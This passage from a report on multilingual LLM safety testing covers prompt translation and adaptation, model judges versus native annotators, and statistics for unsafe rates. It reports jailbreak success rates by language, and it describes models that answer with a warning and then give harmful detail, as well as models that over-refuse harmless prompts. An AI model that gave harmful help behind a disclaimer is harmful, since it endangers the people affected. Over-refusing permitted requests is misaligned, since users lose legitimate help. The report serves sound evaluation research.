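The largest differences in the 2023 results remain even after allowing for poor translations. If all 40 poor translations had been in Bengali, and each had wrongly added one to ChatGPT's 89 unsafe answers, the other 49 would still give an unsafe rate of 15.6%, compared with 2.2% in Chinese.

Poor translations could easily account for small differences between languages. GPT-4 gave 16 unsafe answers in Thai and 12 in Korean, a difference of only four, while the three audited languages had about 13 poor translations each on average. Findings about individual prompts, such as how little ChatGPT's unsafe answers overlapped between languages, are also less reliable than they seemed, because some translations changed the request.

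The harmless prompts lower every unsafe rate. If none of the 45 drew an unsafe answer, removing them would multiply the rate in every language by 315 ÷ 270, or about 1.17. ChatGPT's Bengali rate would rise from 28.3% to 33.0%, but the ratios between languages, including the threefold one, would stay the same.

### Adapting prompts to a country

A prompt can be translated accurately and still seem odd in the new language. Native speakers examined 30 MultiJail translations that had the top quality rating and an extreme language gap, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mention American institutions such as the FBI. In five of the 12, the request also came across differently in the other language, for example as less threatening or more formal. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible cause of some large gaps.

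Cultural adaptation means rewriting a prompt so that its names, places, laws and idioms fit the speakers of the target language. It requires people who know both cultures. Mustafa and Wu report that these people earned 19 to 54 dollars an hour for their work on RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages. Adaptation can also be superficial. The data for CultureGuard, a guard model (a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harmful content), replace the American Social Security number with India's Aadhaar number but keep a Western list of harms.

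Akinode and colleagues prepared two versions of 100 harmful English prompts for each of their seven languages, a faithful translation and an adaptation with African names and settings. Models refused the adapted prompts least often. However, the originals contained few names, so adapting them usually added detail, which may itself have affected the refusals.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, separated language from setting more carefully. Their test has 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. For 670 requests that mention particular institutions or places, professional translators helped produce four versions:

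| | English text | Korean text |
|---|---|---|
| American setting | original | translation |
| Korean setting | adaptation | adaptation and translation |

Comparisons across a row show the effect of language, and those down a column show the effect of setting. The other 565 requests mention no country, so they need only an English and a Korean version.

Fourteen models answered the requests, and a panel of model judges scored the harm in each answer, giving more weight to more dangerous information. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the gap between Korean and English was also clearly smaller in a Korean setting than in an American one. A translated test that kept the American setting would have missed both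 effects of the setting.

Korean may have looked safer because translation weakened the prompts. The English originals contained wording meant to get past safeguards, which their writers had refined through repeated attempts on American models. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. Five closed models still complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average. But five open models, which had looked safer in Korean with the original prompts, now complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points.

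Models also refused more harmless prompts in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as many, so some of the apparent safety in Korean was general caution. In two other Korean tests, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, cultural adaptation made unsafe answers more common. These tests used different kinds of prompts, and KSAFE-MM included images, so the effect of adaptation probably depends on the topics and form of the prompts.

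### Writing local questions

Adapted questions start from an existing test's list of harms, which may leave out subjects that matter locally. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) combines adapted and new questions in a test for Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian. The researchers translated a Chinese safety test through English and replaced Chinese references with local ones, which gave 2,724 general questions in each language. Native speakers then wrote 1,062 questions about Kazakhstan, which appear in both languages, and 597 about Russia, which appear only in Russian. The new questions cover politics, disputed history, ethnic relations, social customs and law.

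The table gives unsafe rates, calculated from the published counts, for five of the 12 models. For Russian, "Local" includes the questions about Russia.

| Unsafe rate (%) | Kazakh, general | Kazakh, local | Russian, general | Russian, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.4 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.6 | 23.2 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 33.2 | 6.8 | 29.2 |
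| YandexGPT | 9.0 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

In Kazakh, GPT-4o was about six times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a local question as to a general one, and in Russian it was more than nine times as likely. YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, was the least safe of the five models on general questions in Russian but the safest on local ones. Part of the difference between local and general results may come from the judging, because GPT-4o labelled the answers and used separate criteria for local questions.

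The mix of questions can also distort a comparison between languages. Over the whole test, Llama-3.1-70B had an unsafe rate of 12.0% in Kazakh and 14.5% in Russian, but the Russian set contains the additional questions about Russia. On 500 harmful questions with the same meaning in both languages, the model gave 50 unsafe answers in Kazakh and 34 in Russian. It gave 86 when the questions mixed the two languages within a sentence, as many people in Kazakhstan do. GPT-4o and Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Kazakh than in Russian on the matched questions, but Goloburda and colleagues warn that models may have failed to recognise the risk in a Kazakh question and replied with general information.

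In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) wrote 2,951 prompts directly in Albanian rather than translating a source list. The prompts average fewer than nine tokens and imitate what people might type into a chatbot. Some are written from the viewpoint of a young or vulnerable person asking about health, family or pressure at school, so they represent ordinary speakers better than an attacker's opening line does. Comparing results with English is harder, because the English versions are unedited Google Translate output and their translation errors would affect the comparison. The prompts are all in Standard Albanian, without dialect or slang. Zaghouani and colleagues released them without testing any models.

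The way new prompts are selected can also make them hard to compare. Akinode and colleagues collected 343 new prompts about African subjects but removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The remaining prompts are harder by design, especially for GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested.

### Local experts and guard models

UbuntuGuard falls between native writing and machine translation because local experts supplied only its subjects. It starts from a Google project in which 155 professionals from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries about local risks in seven languages. Abdullahi and colleagues used some of the English queries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each query, and two other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot follows or breaks those rules. Software then translated the rules and conversations.

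The test measures whether a model can tell when a conversation breaks the rules. Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models. The table shows results for the guard models and DeepSeek-3.1, the general-purpose model that did best with everything translated. The F1 score, here out of 100, is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

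| F1 score | All in English | English rules, translated conversation | All translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
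| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Every model in the table except PolyGuard did worse in the African languages. The drop must come mostly from the languages or the translations rather than the local subject matter, because the English versions describe the same African situations and the general models scored between 94 and 99 on them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points when the rules were translated as well as the conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that its safety training fits English too closely, but the rules were also the text Google Translate translated worst.

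Llama Guard 3, NeMoGuard, PolyGuard, CultureGuard and Qwen3Guard score low in English for a different reason: they apply fixed categories of harm, while the correct answer in this test depends on rules written for each case. For these models, the change in score from English to the African languages is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Languages without a test

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 measure safety and 10 measure general ability. Eight of the 37 use only natively written material, two use only translations, and two use only model-generated text. The other 25 mix these sources.

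Only seven of the 27 safety tests focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability tests. Researchers evidently know how to collect native text in these languages but have seldom done so for safety tests. Mustafa and Wu find that Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. Natively written safety tests are most developed for languages with institutional backing, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali.

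The review leaves out the Kazakh test by Goloburda and colleagues and the African tests by Abdullahi and colleagues and Akinode and colleagues, which fill a small part of the gap. Even these tests mostly cover widely spoken languages, and Akinode and colleagues deliberately included only better-resourced African languages.

A test's coverage of a language can also be narrow. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety tests make no real provision for dialect or for mixing languages, though the count is approximate because they often disagreed on this point when scoring the same tests independently. The omission matters because in IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, models that seemed safe with formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

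Having native speakers write the prompts is hard to organise, and it doesn't guarantee a representative set. AfriHate, a hate speech collection in 15 African languages, took the work of more than 20 institutions. AraSafe draws on 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds come from Egypt.

### A checklist for building a prompt set

Mustafa and Wu recommend using native material and local categories of harm, covering dialects, reporting results separately for each language, and measuring over-refusal. The list below adds precautions against faults found in existing tests.

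1. Decide what the test is for. Use parallel prompts to measure the effect of language, and locally written prompts to estimate the risk to speakers in a particular country. If you need both, report them separately.
2. Have people check the source prompts before translation. Move harmless ones to a separate set for measuring over-refusal, and explain slang to the translators.
3. Don't refine or filter prompts with a model that you will later test, and don't refine them in only one language. Include plain requests.
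4. Have a native speaker correct every translation and a second one confirm that it still makes the same request. Fluency alone is not enough.
5. Set the rule for rejecting translations in advance. If a prompt fails in one language, repair it or drop it from the comparison in all of them.
6. When adapting prompts to a country, keep the plain translations too, so that you can separate the effect of the setting from that of the language.
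7. Recruit local writers from different regions and backgrounds, and let them add categories of harm. Include dialect, informal writing and mixed language where people use them, and label these prompts.
8. Publish the number of prompts by language, subject and method of preparation, along with the translation ratings.

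## Judging the answers

A test in ten languages can produce thousands of answers, and each one needs a label. Researchers can label English translations of the answers, or they can have native speakers or a model judge label the originals. All three methods produce errors, and if a method produces more of them in some languages than in others, the errors can look like a difference in safety.

### Native speakers, translation and model judges

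Native speakers disagree with one another, though researchers usually treat their labels as the truth. In *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a test of toxic text in 28 languages, three professional annotators per language scored the same items. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Many tests have only one annotator per language, so nobody can tell how many labels a second annotator would have changed.

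Translation lets people label answers in languages they can't read, as Deng and colleagues did in their pilot. But it can turn broken text into fluent English or lose the detail that made an answer harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had GPT-4o label answers in lower-resource languages both in the original and after machine translation into English. The two labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched for only 60.3% to 85.5%. GPT-4o often labelled the same answer differently after translation, but these figures don't show which label was right.

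Using a model to judge answers in their original language avoids translation, but the model has to be competent in that language. Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi score 400 answers for harm on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as the speaker 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. For the lower-resource languages, where the judge was most likely to make mistakes, they relied on translation and other model judges instead.

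Researchers often use model judges without checking their accuracy in the language being judged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's answers with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight papers contained no check, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages.

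Judges sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges disagreed about English answers. One judge, Haiku, labelled most answers in one category unsafe because, by its standard, a chatbot should not give any advice in regulated fields. Changing the judge may therefore change the definition of "safe" used in a test.

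### The joint test by government institutes

A joint test by government AI institutes compared a model judge with native speakers in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore led the work, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes had run the tests by February 2025 and published the results in January 2026. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

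The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The published results call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. The English test had 699 prompts:

| Type of harm | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions) | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
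| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. They ran only part of the test in some languages. Cantonese had about 150 prompts and Farsi about 250, none of them jailbreaking prompts.

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers then answered the same two questions, and their labels took precedence in the published results.

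On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results in the other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They also lagged in Japanese and Mandarin, which are not low-resource languages. The two models' averages differed by 11.4 points, about as much as the largest gaps between English and the other languages. In Swahili the models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm.

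Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered these prompts acceptably only about half the time. In Japanese, the attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English. In most languages, safeguards were strongest for intellectual property.

The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. Acceptability in English was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. Overall averages can hide such differences. The models' average results in French were within about a point of English, but their French results were 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking.

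These results are only indicative because they come from two models, a single run per language and few annotators. The jailbreaking prompts also put the developer's instructions and the user's text in one message, so the models could not easily distinguish the instructions they should follow.

The models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One of them answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts and 35% of the Farsi prompts in English, and one model answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. The test therefore shows how the models handled Telugu prompts, but provides much less evidence about whether the text they write in Telugu is safe.

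### Disagreement between the judge and the annotators

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%.

The disagreement rates don't show that the judge understood Swahili better than Japanese, because they also depend on the mix of prompts. Jailbreaking prompts produced the most disagreement in every language in which the institutes tested them, except English. The published rates also seem to combine the questions about acceptability and refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed more often about refusals.

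The results also depend on how people labelled the answers. The spreadsheet used for Swahili showed the judge's label and reasons next to the space for the human label, which may have encouraged annotators to agree with the judge. The Japanese annotators could also see the judge's labels, which their institute recommends hiding in future. In Korean, four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply and occasionally changed their own labels on a second reading.

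The Japanese institute published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model, excluding jailbreaking:

| Number of answers in Japanese | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Judge also called them unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Judge called unacceptable, annotators accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Judge also called them refusals | 67 | 150 |

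The judge agreed with the annotators on whether an answer was acceptable for 90% of Model 1's answers and 95% of Model 2's. Agreement was high because most answers were acceptable and the judge never marked an acceptable answer as unacceptable. But it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's, so a tester using the judge alone would have reported unacceptable rates of 10.3% and 2.8% instead of 20.3% and 7.5%.

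### Warnings followed by harmful detail

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The model explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the annotator rejected it because the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

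Such answers appeared in several languages. In English, they were the reason privacy questions caused the most disagreement. In one Telugu case, a model replied in English with step-by-step instructions for a deceptive advertising campaign, followed by a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer, citing the discussion of ethics.

A warning can also lead a judge to miss a small harmful detail. Some Farsi answers were safe overall but ended with risky advice that the judge missed, such as using a popular messaging app to share sensitive government information.

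Human annotators were not entirely consistent in labelling answers that combine a warning with harmful detail. The Cantonese annotator accepted one such answer because the guidelines seemed to require it, but found the rule questionable. Annotators in other languages rejected similar answers. If the instructions don't say how to label these answers, annotators in different countries will make up their own rules, and their labels will no longer be comparable across languages.

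A clearer approach is to ask whether the answer contains help that someone could use to cause harm, and to record warnings and refusals separately. The judge and the annotators should also read the whole answer, since its opening may be misleading.

### Unreadable answers and indirect refusals

A gibberish answer contains no harmful information, so it can be counted as safe unless testers label invalid answers separately. In the joint test, "acceptable" answers were supposed to be relevant as well as safe, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label during the work. Even so, many of the Telugu answers marked harmless had nothing to do with the prompt.

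Nawal and colleagues gave models harmful requests along with the address of a web page containing relevant help, and recorded whether each model opened the page and what it then answered. In one experiment, four small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. A model-based audit classified only 40.0% of their non-harmful answers as genuine refusals, and another 51.5% as either excuses about the language or failed attempts to answer.

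A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading, as the results for one of those models, Llama-3.2-3B, show. Once it had opened the page, it gave harmful answers 40.0% of the time for English requests but only 10.8% for Swahili ones. However, it opened the page for 98.0% of the Swahili requests and 64.2% of the English ones, so it turned down fewer harmful requests in Swahili at the first step. Its low harm rate afterwards probably owed much to its weak Swahili.

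A chatbot can have a low unsafe rate even when it understands the requests. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of the answers they checked from the Grok models. A tester can check whether incomprehension explains a low rate by reading a sample of the safe answers and separating refusals from failures to understand.

Judges can also miss a refusal because it doesn't sound like an English one. English refusals often begin with "I cannot", but the models' Farsi refusals tended to explain first and decline later, or offered a legal alternative without ever saying no. The institutes suggest that this reflects cultures where blunt refusal is impolite, and they saw similar behaviour in French, Japanese and Korean. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only when they came at the beginning of the answer. Indirectness isn't always the cause, since the judge also missed a Swahili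 refusal that opened with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

In the Japanese counts above, the judge failed to detect 85 of Model 1's 152 refusals but still labelled all 85 answers acceptable. These errors therefore lowered the reported refusal rate without raising the unsafe rate. In a test that counts an answer as safe only if the judge detects a refusal, the same errors would make the model look much more dangerous in Japanese. They would also distort a test of over-refusal by making polite refusals of harmless questions look like helpful answers.

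### Subtle harm

Using RTP-LX, de Wynter and colleagues found that models are better at judging open violence than insinuation. Translators adapted 1,000 toxic English prompts from Reddit to each language. Native speakers added 50 to 100 prompts per language that contained no obvious abuse but could lead to something offensive in their culture. Ten models then scored the text for eight kinds of harm.

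Llama Guard, a guard model, matched the annotators' exact labels most often, but it ranked second to last once de Wynter and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. Most items had similar labels, so a model could often match the annotators by giving the same label almost every time. GPT-4 Turbo did best after the correction, although its agreement with the annotators was 0.22 below their agreement with one another.

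The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well. They did poorly on bias, attacks on people's identity and microaggressions, such as a compliment that relies on a stereotype. They often labelled text as either harmless or extremely harmful and skipped the middle of the scale. Agreement with people was up to about 10% lower in the tested languages with the least data. The gap could be larger in languages with even less data, because most of the languages that de Wynter and colleagues called low-resource were in class 3 of the Joshi ranking, above the classes with the least data.

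These results concern toxic text, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent moderation systems still have trouble telling hateful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, including two current guard models, on this task in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems improved in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor in this field.

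Even when a person assigns it, a yes-or-no label can hide subtle differences that a graded scale would record. In the joint test, one prompt suggested denying girls an education. The English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only mildly, saying that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi annotator marked the answer acceptable under the guidelines but warned that it could reinforce sexist beliefs.

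### How many answers native speakers need to check

To assess a judge, a tester needs its detection rate (the share of truly unsafe answers it labels unsafe) and its false-alarm rate (the share of other answers it labels unsafe). The share of answers on which the judge agrees with people is not enough, as the Japanese counts show. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing figures equivalent to the detection and false-alarm rates, with confidence intervals.

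Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two rates to correct the judge's result. The formula comes from work on imperfect medical tests:

corrected unsafe rate = (judge's unsafe rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

False alarms matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will label almost 6% of them unsafe. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 2% in English and 5% in Bengali, the model will appear less safe in Bengali even if nothing else differs.

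Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in Bengali and the judge labels 140 (14%) unsafe. Native speakers then label 300 of the answers, chosen at random, and find 36 unsafe. The judge caught 29 of those 36 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 264 (4.9%). The corrected rate is (14 − 4.9) ÷ (80.6 − 4.9), or 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points.

However, the 300 human labels alone give an unsafe rate of 12%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Using the formula with a judge this inaccurate makes the estimate less precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also identify conditions in which human labels alone work better.

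The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling separately from the answers the judge called unsafe and those it called safe. Native speakers could check 100 of the 140 answers in the first group and 200 of the 860 in the second. If they find 70 unsafe answers in the first sample and 5 in the second, the estimated total is 98 + 21.5 = 119.5, again about 12% of the 1,000 answers. The margin of error falls to about 2.7 points.

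About 300 labels per language is therefore a reasonable starting point for a test of this size. But the difference between two languages checked this way would have a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the tester could not reliably distinguish 12% from 10%.

A check that pools many languages can look convincing even when it barely tests each one. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels with those of two human evaluators on 300 answers, 30 in each of ten languages, and found 93.2% to 96.6% agreement on whether an answer was safe. But a judge that makes no mistakes on 30 randomly chosen answers could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. Native speakers took part for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the text for other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, came from Google Translate.

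The tester also needs to check each model separately unless there is evidence that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. In the Japanese data, the judge detected 51% of Model 1's unacceptable answers and 37% of Model 2's. Applying Model 1's detection rate to Model 2 would give a corrected unacceptable rate of 5.4%, whereas the annotators found 7.5%. The difference in detection rates could be due to chance, since Model 2 gave only 30 unacceptable answers, but a tester who checked only Model 1 would not have seen the difference at all.

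A second judge helps testers choose which answers people should read. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) used two judges to label every answer. The judges came from different companies, neither of which supplied a model under test. Answers on which the judges disagree are good candidates for human review, but testers still need to check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, because both may accept the same misleading warning.

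Labeling 300 answers costs little compared with building a test. RTP-LX annotators earned between $10 and $46.50 an hour. At two minutes per answer, one annotator would need ten hours, which would cost $100 to $465 per language for each model. Adding a second annotator would double the cost but let the tester measure how often native speakers disagree.

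## Calculating rates that can be compared

Once every answer has a label, a tester can calculate an unsafe rate for each language. Several methods are reasonable, and the choice can change which model or language looks safest.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a model gives 14 unsafe, 56 safe and 30 invalid answers to 100 Bengali prompts. The unsafe rate is 14% if we divide by all 100 answers, but 20% if we divide by only the 70 valid ones.

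The 14% figure estimates how often someone who sends such a prompt gets a harmful answer from the current model. The 20% figure estimates how often the model's answer is unsafe when it is valid. Neither predicts what would happen if the developer improved the model's Bengali. The rate could then be anywhere from 14%, if all 30 invalid answers became safe, to 44%, if they all became unsafe. It would be 20% if the model answered those 30 prompts unsafely as often as the other 70, which is doubtful if it failed on them because they were harder.

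Excluding invalid answers also changes published results. On MultiJail, GPT-4's unsafe rate is 12.7% in Bengali and 11.4% in Javanese when all answers are counted, but 13.2% in both languages when invalid answers are excluded. Excluding them raises Vicuna's unsafe rate in the low-resource languages from 29% to about 76%. For comparison, 57% of all its English answers are unsafe.

Leaving out invalid answers can also create a gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives rates as a share of the answers that could be scored. By that measure, the open model Apertus-70B was unsafe 4.3% of the time in English and 9.0% in Amharic. But the model got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic prompts, so the 9.0% is based on a minority of them. As a share of all Amharic prompts, the rate would be below 4.5%, which is at most slightly above the English rate.

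Labelling every answer either safe or unsafe hides the problem, because confused answers count as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a model that would score 96% for safety under such labels on harmful prompts in mixed languages, although only 66% of its answers were real refusals and about 30% were confused. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, likewise attributes much of the apparent safety where comprehension is low to a failure to engage with the prompt.

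The simplest remedy is to publish all three counts so that readers can calculate either rate. *The Language Barrier* (2024) did something similar by reporting how often GPT-4 followed the request as well as how often it gave harmful answers. GPT-4 gave relevant answers about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and almost always in high-resource ones.

### Ratios and differences

A tester can express the gap between two languages as a ratio ("three times as likely") or as a difference in percentage points. The ratio is unstable when the English rate is close to zero, and undefined when it is zero. On MultiJail, ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe answers in English and 89 in Bengali, a ratio of 44.5. The ratio would have been about 30 with one more unsafe answer in English, and 89 with one fewer. The difference between the rates, 27.6 percentage points, would have changed by only 0.3 points in either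 case.

Similar ratios can also describe very different amounts of harm, as two other models in *How I Aligned Your Model* show:

| Model | English (%) | Amharic (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 (8B) | 2.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Over 10,000 scored answers, the gap is about 60 additional unsafe answers from the first model and 470 from the second. The first ratio is also imprecise because the published rates are rounded. An English rate published as 0.3% could be from 0.25% to 0.35%, so the ratio could be between about 2.4 and 3.8.

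Differences can mislead as well, because a model that is equally unsafe in every language has a difference of zero. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual evaluation, groups ten models by how much their unsafe rates rose from English to low-resource languages. The group with the smallest rise, under six points, had high unsafe rates in every language, so the size of the rise alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

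Welo Data also reports that the "unsafe odds" were 60–90% higher in two African language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, so they are not rates. If the unsafe rate in the Indo-European languages were 20% (an invented figure), the odds would be 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 60–90% gives odds of 0.40 to 0.475, or unsafe rates of about 29% to 32%. A reader who mistook odds for rates would expect 32% to 38%.

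### How much could be chance

An unsafe rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate, and another set of similar prompts would give a somewhat different one. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) is a good example because the test is small and the counts are public. Gaikwad ran prompts from HarmBench, a standard English set of harmful requests, on Llama-3.1-8B in English and five other languages. One open model translated the prompts and another labelled the answers. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

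Gaikwad began with 100 prompts but left out the 25 about copyright. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so those prompts measured ability instead of safety. That left 50 standard prompts and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with a background text.

| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Overall rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
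|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–4.9 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7 | 2.9–14.7 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3 | 4.6–18.0 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3 | 4.6–18.0 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7 | 5.5–19.7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7 | 5.5–19.7 |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, which Gaikwad used for the two groups of prompts separately. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

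[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Swahili, *p* is 8/75, or 0.107. The part in square brackets is 0.132 ± 0.074, and dividing by 1.051 gives limits of 0.055 and 0.197. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 19.7%.

For English, *p* is zero and the upper limit simplifies to *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²), or 3.84 ÷ 78.84, which is 4.9%. A more familiar textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 0% ± 0%. That range is too narrow, because a model with a true unsafe rate of 2% would still answer all 75 prompts safely about 22% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 380 prompts with no unsafe answers.

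The results don't support a ranking of the five other languages because their intervals overlap almost completely. The difference from English is clearer, but it depends on the contextual prompts. On the standard prompts, the model gave 11 unsafe answers out of 250 in the other languages and none out of 50 in English. Even if language made no difference, there would be about a 13% chance that all 11 unsafe answers were in the other languages.

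These intervals account only for chance in which prompts were included in the test, not for errors by the translation system or the judge. No Yoruba speaker checked the six contextual answers in Yoruba that the judge labeled unsafe. Gaikwad found that filtering translations more strictly changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points, but did not run a similar check on the judge.

### The same prompts in several languages

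Gaikwad also pooled the five languages, which gives 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), compared with 0 out of 75 in English. According to a Fisher exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 0.13% of the time.

That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from only 75 prompts. A prompt that gets a harmful answer in Hindi is more likely than average to get one in Swahili, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. The "design effect" measures this loss as 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *r* is the correlation between them. With five languages and an invented correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 375 answers are worth 125 independent ones. The interval for the pooled rate widens from 6.8–12.7% to 5.4–15.7%.

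At the extreme, the model might treat each prompt the same way in all five languages. The 35 unsafe answers would then come from about seven prompts, and the test would amount to 75 comparisons between English and "not English", seven of which showed a difference. If language made no difference, the chance of all seven favouring English would be 1 in 128, or 0.8%, about six times Gaikwad's figure. This would still be evidence of a contrast with English, though less certain. The result also applies only to the five languages tested, because Gaikwad did not choose them at random from the world's languages.

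For a comparison between two languages, on the other hand, using the same prompts is an advantage. The next table shows invented results for 200 prompts in English and Bengali:

| | Safe in Bengali | Unsafe in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 168 | 18 |
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 10 |

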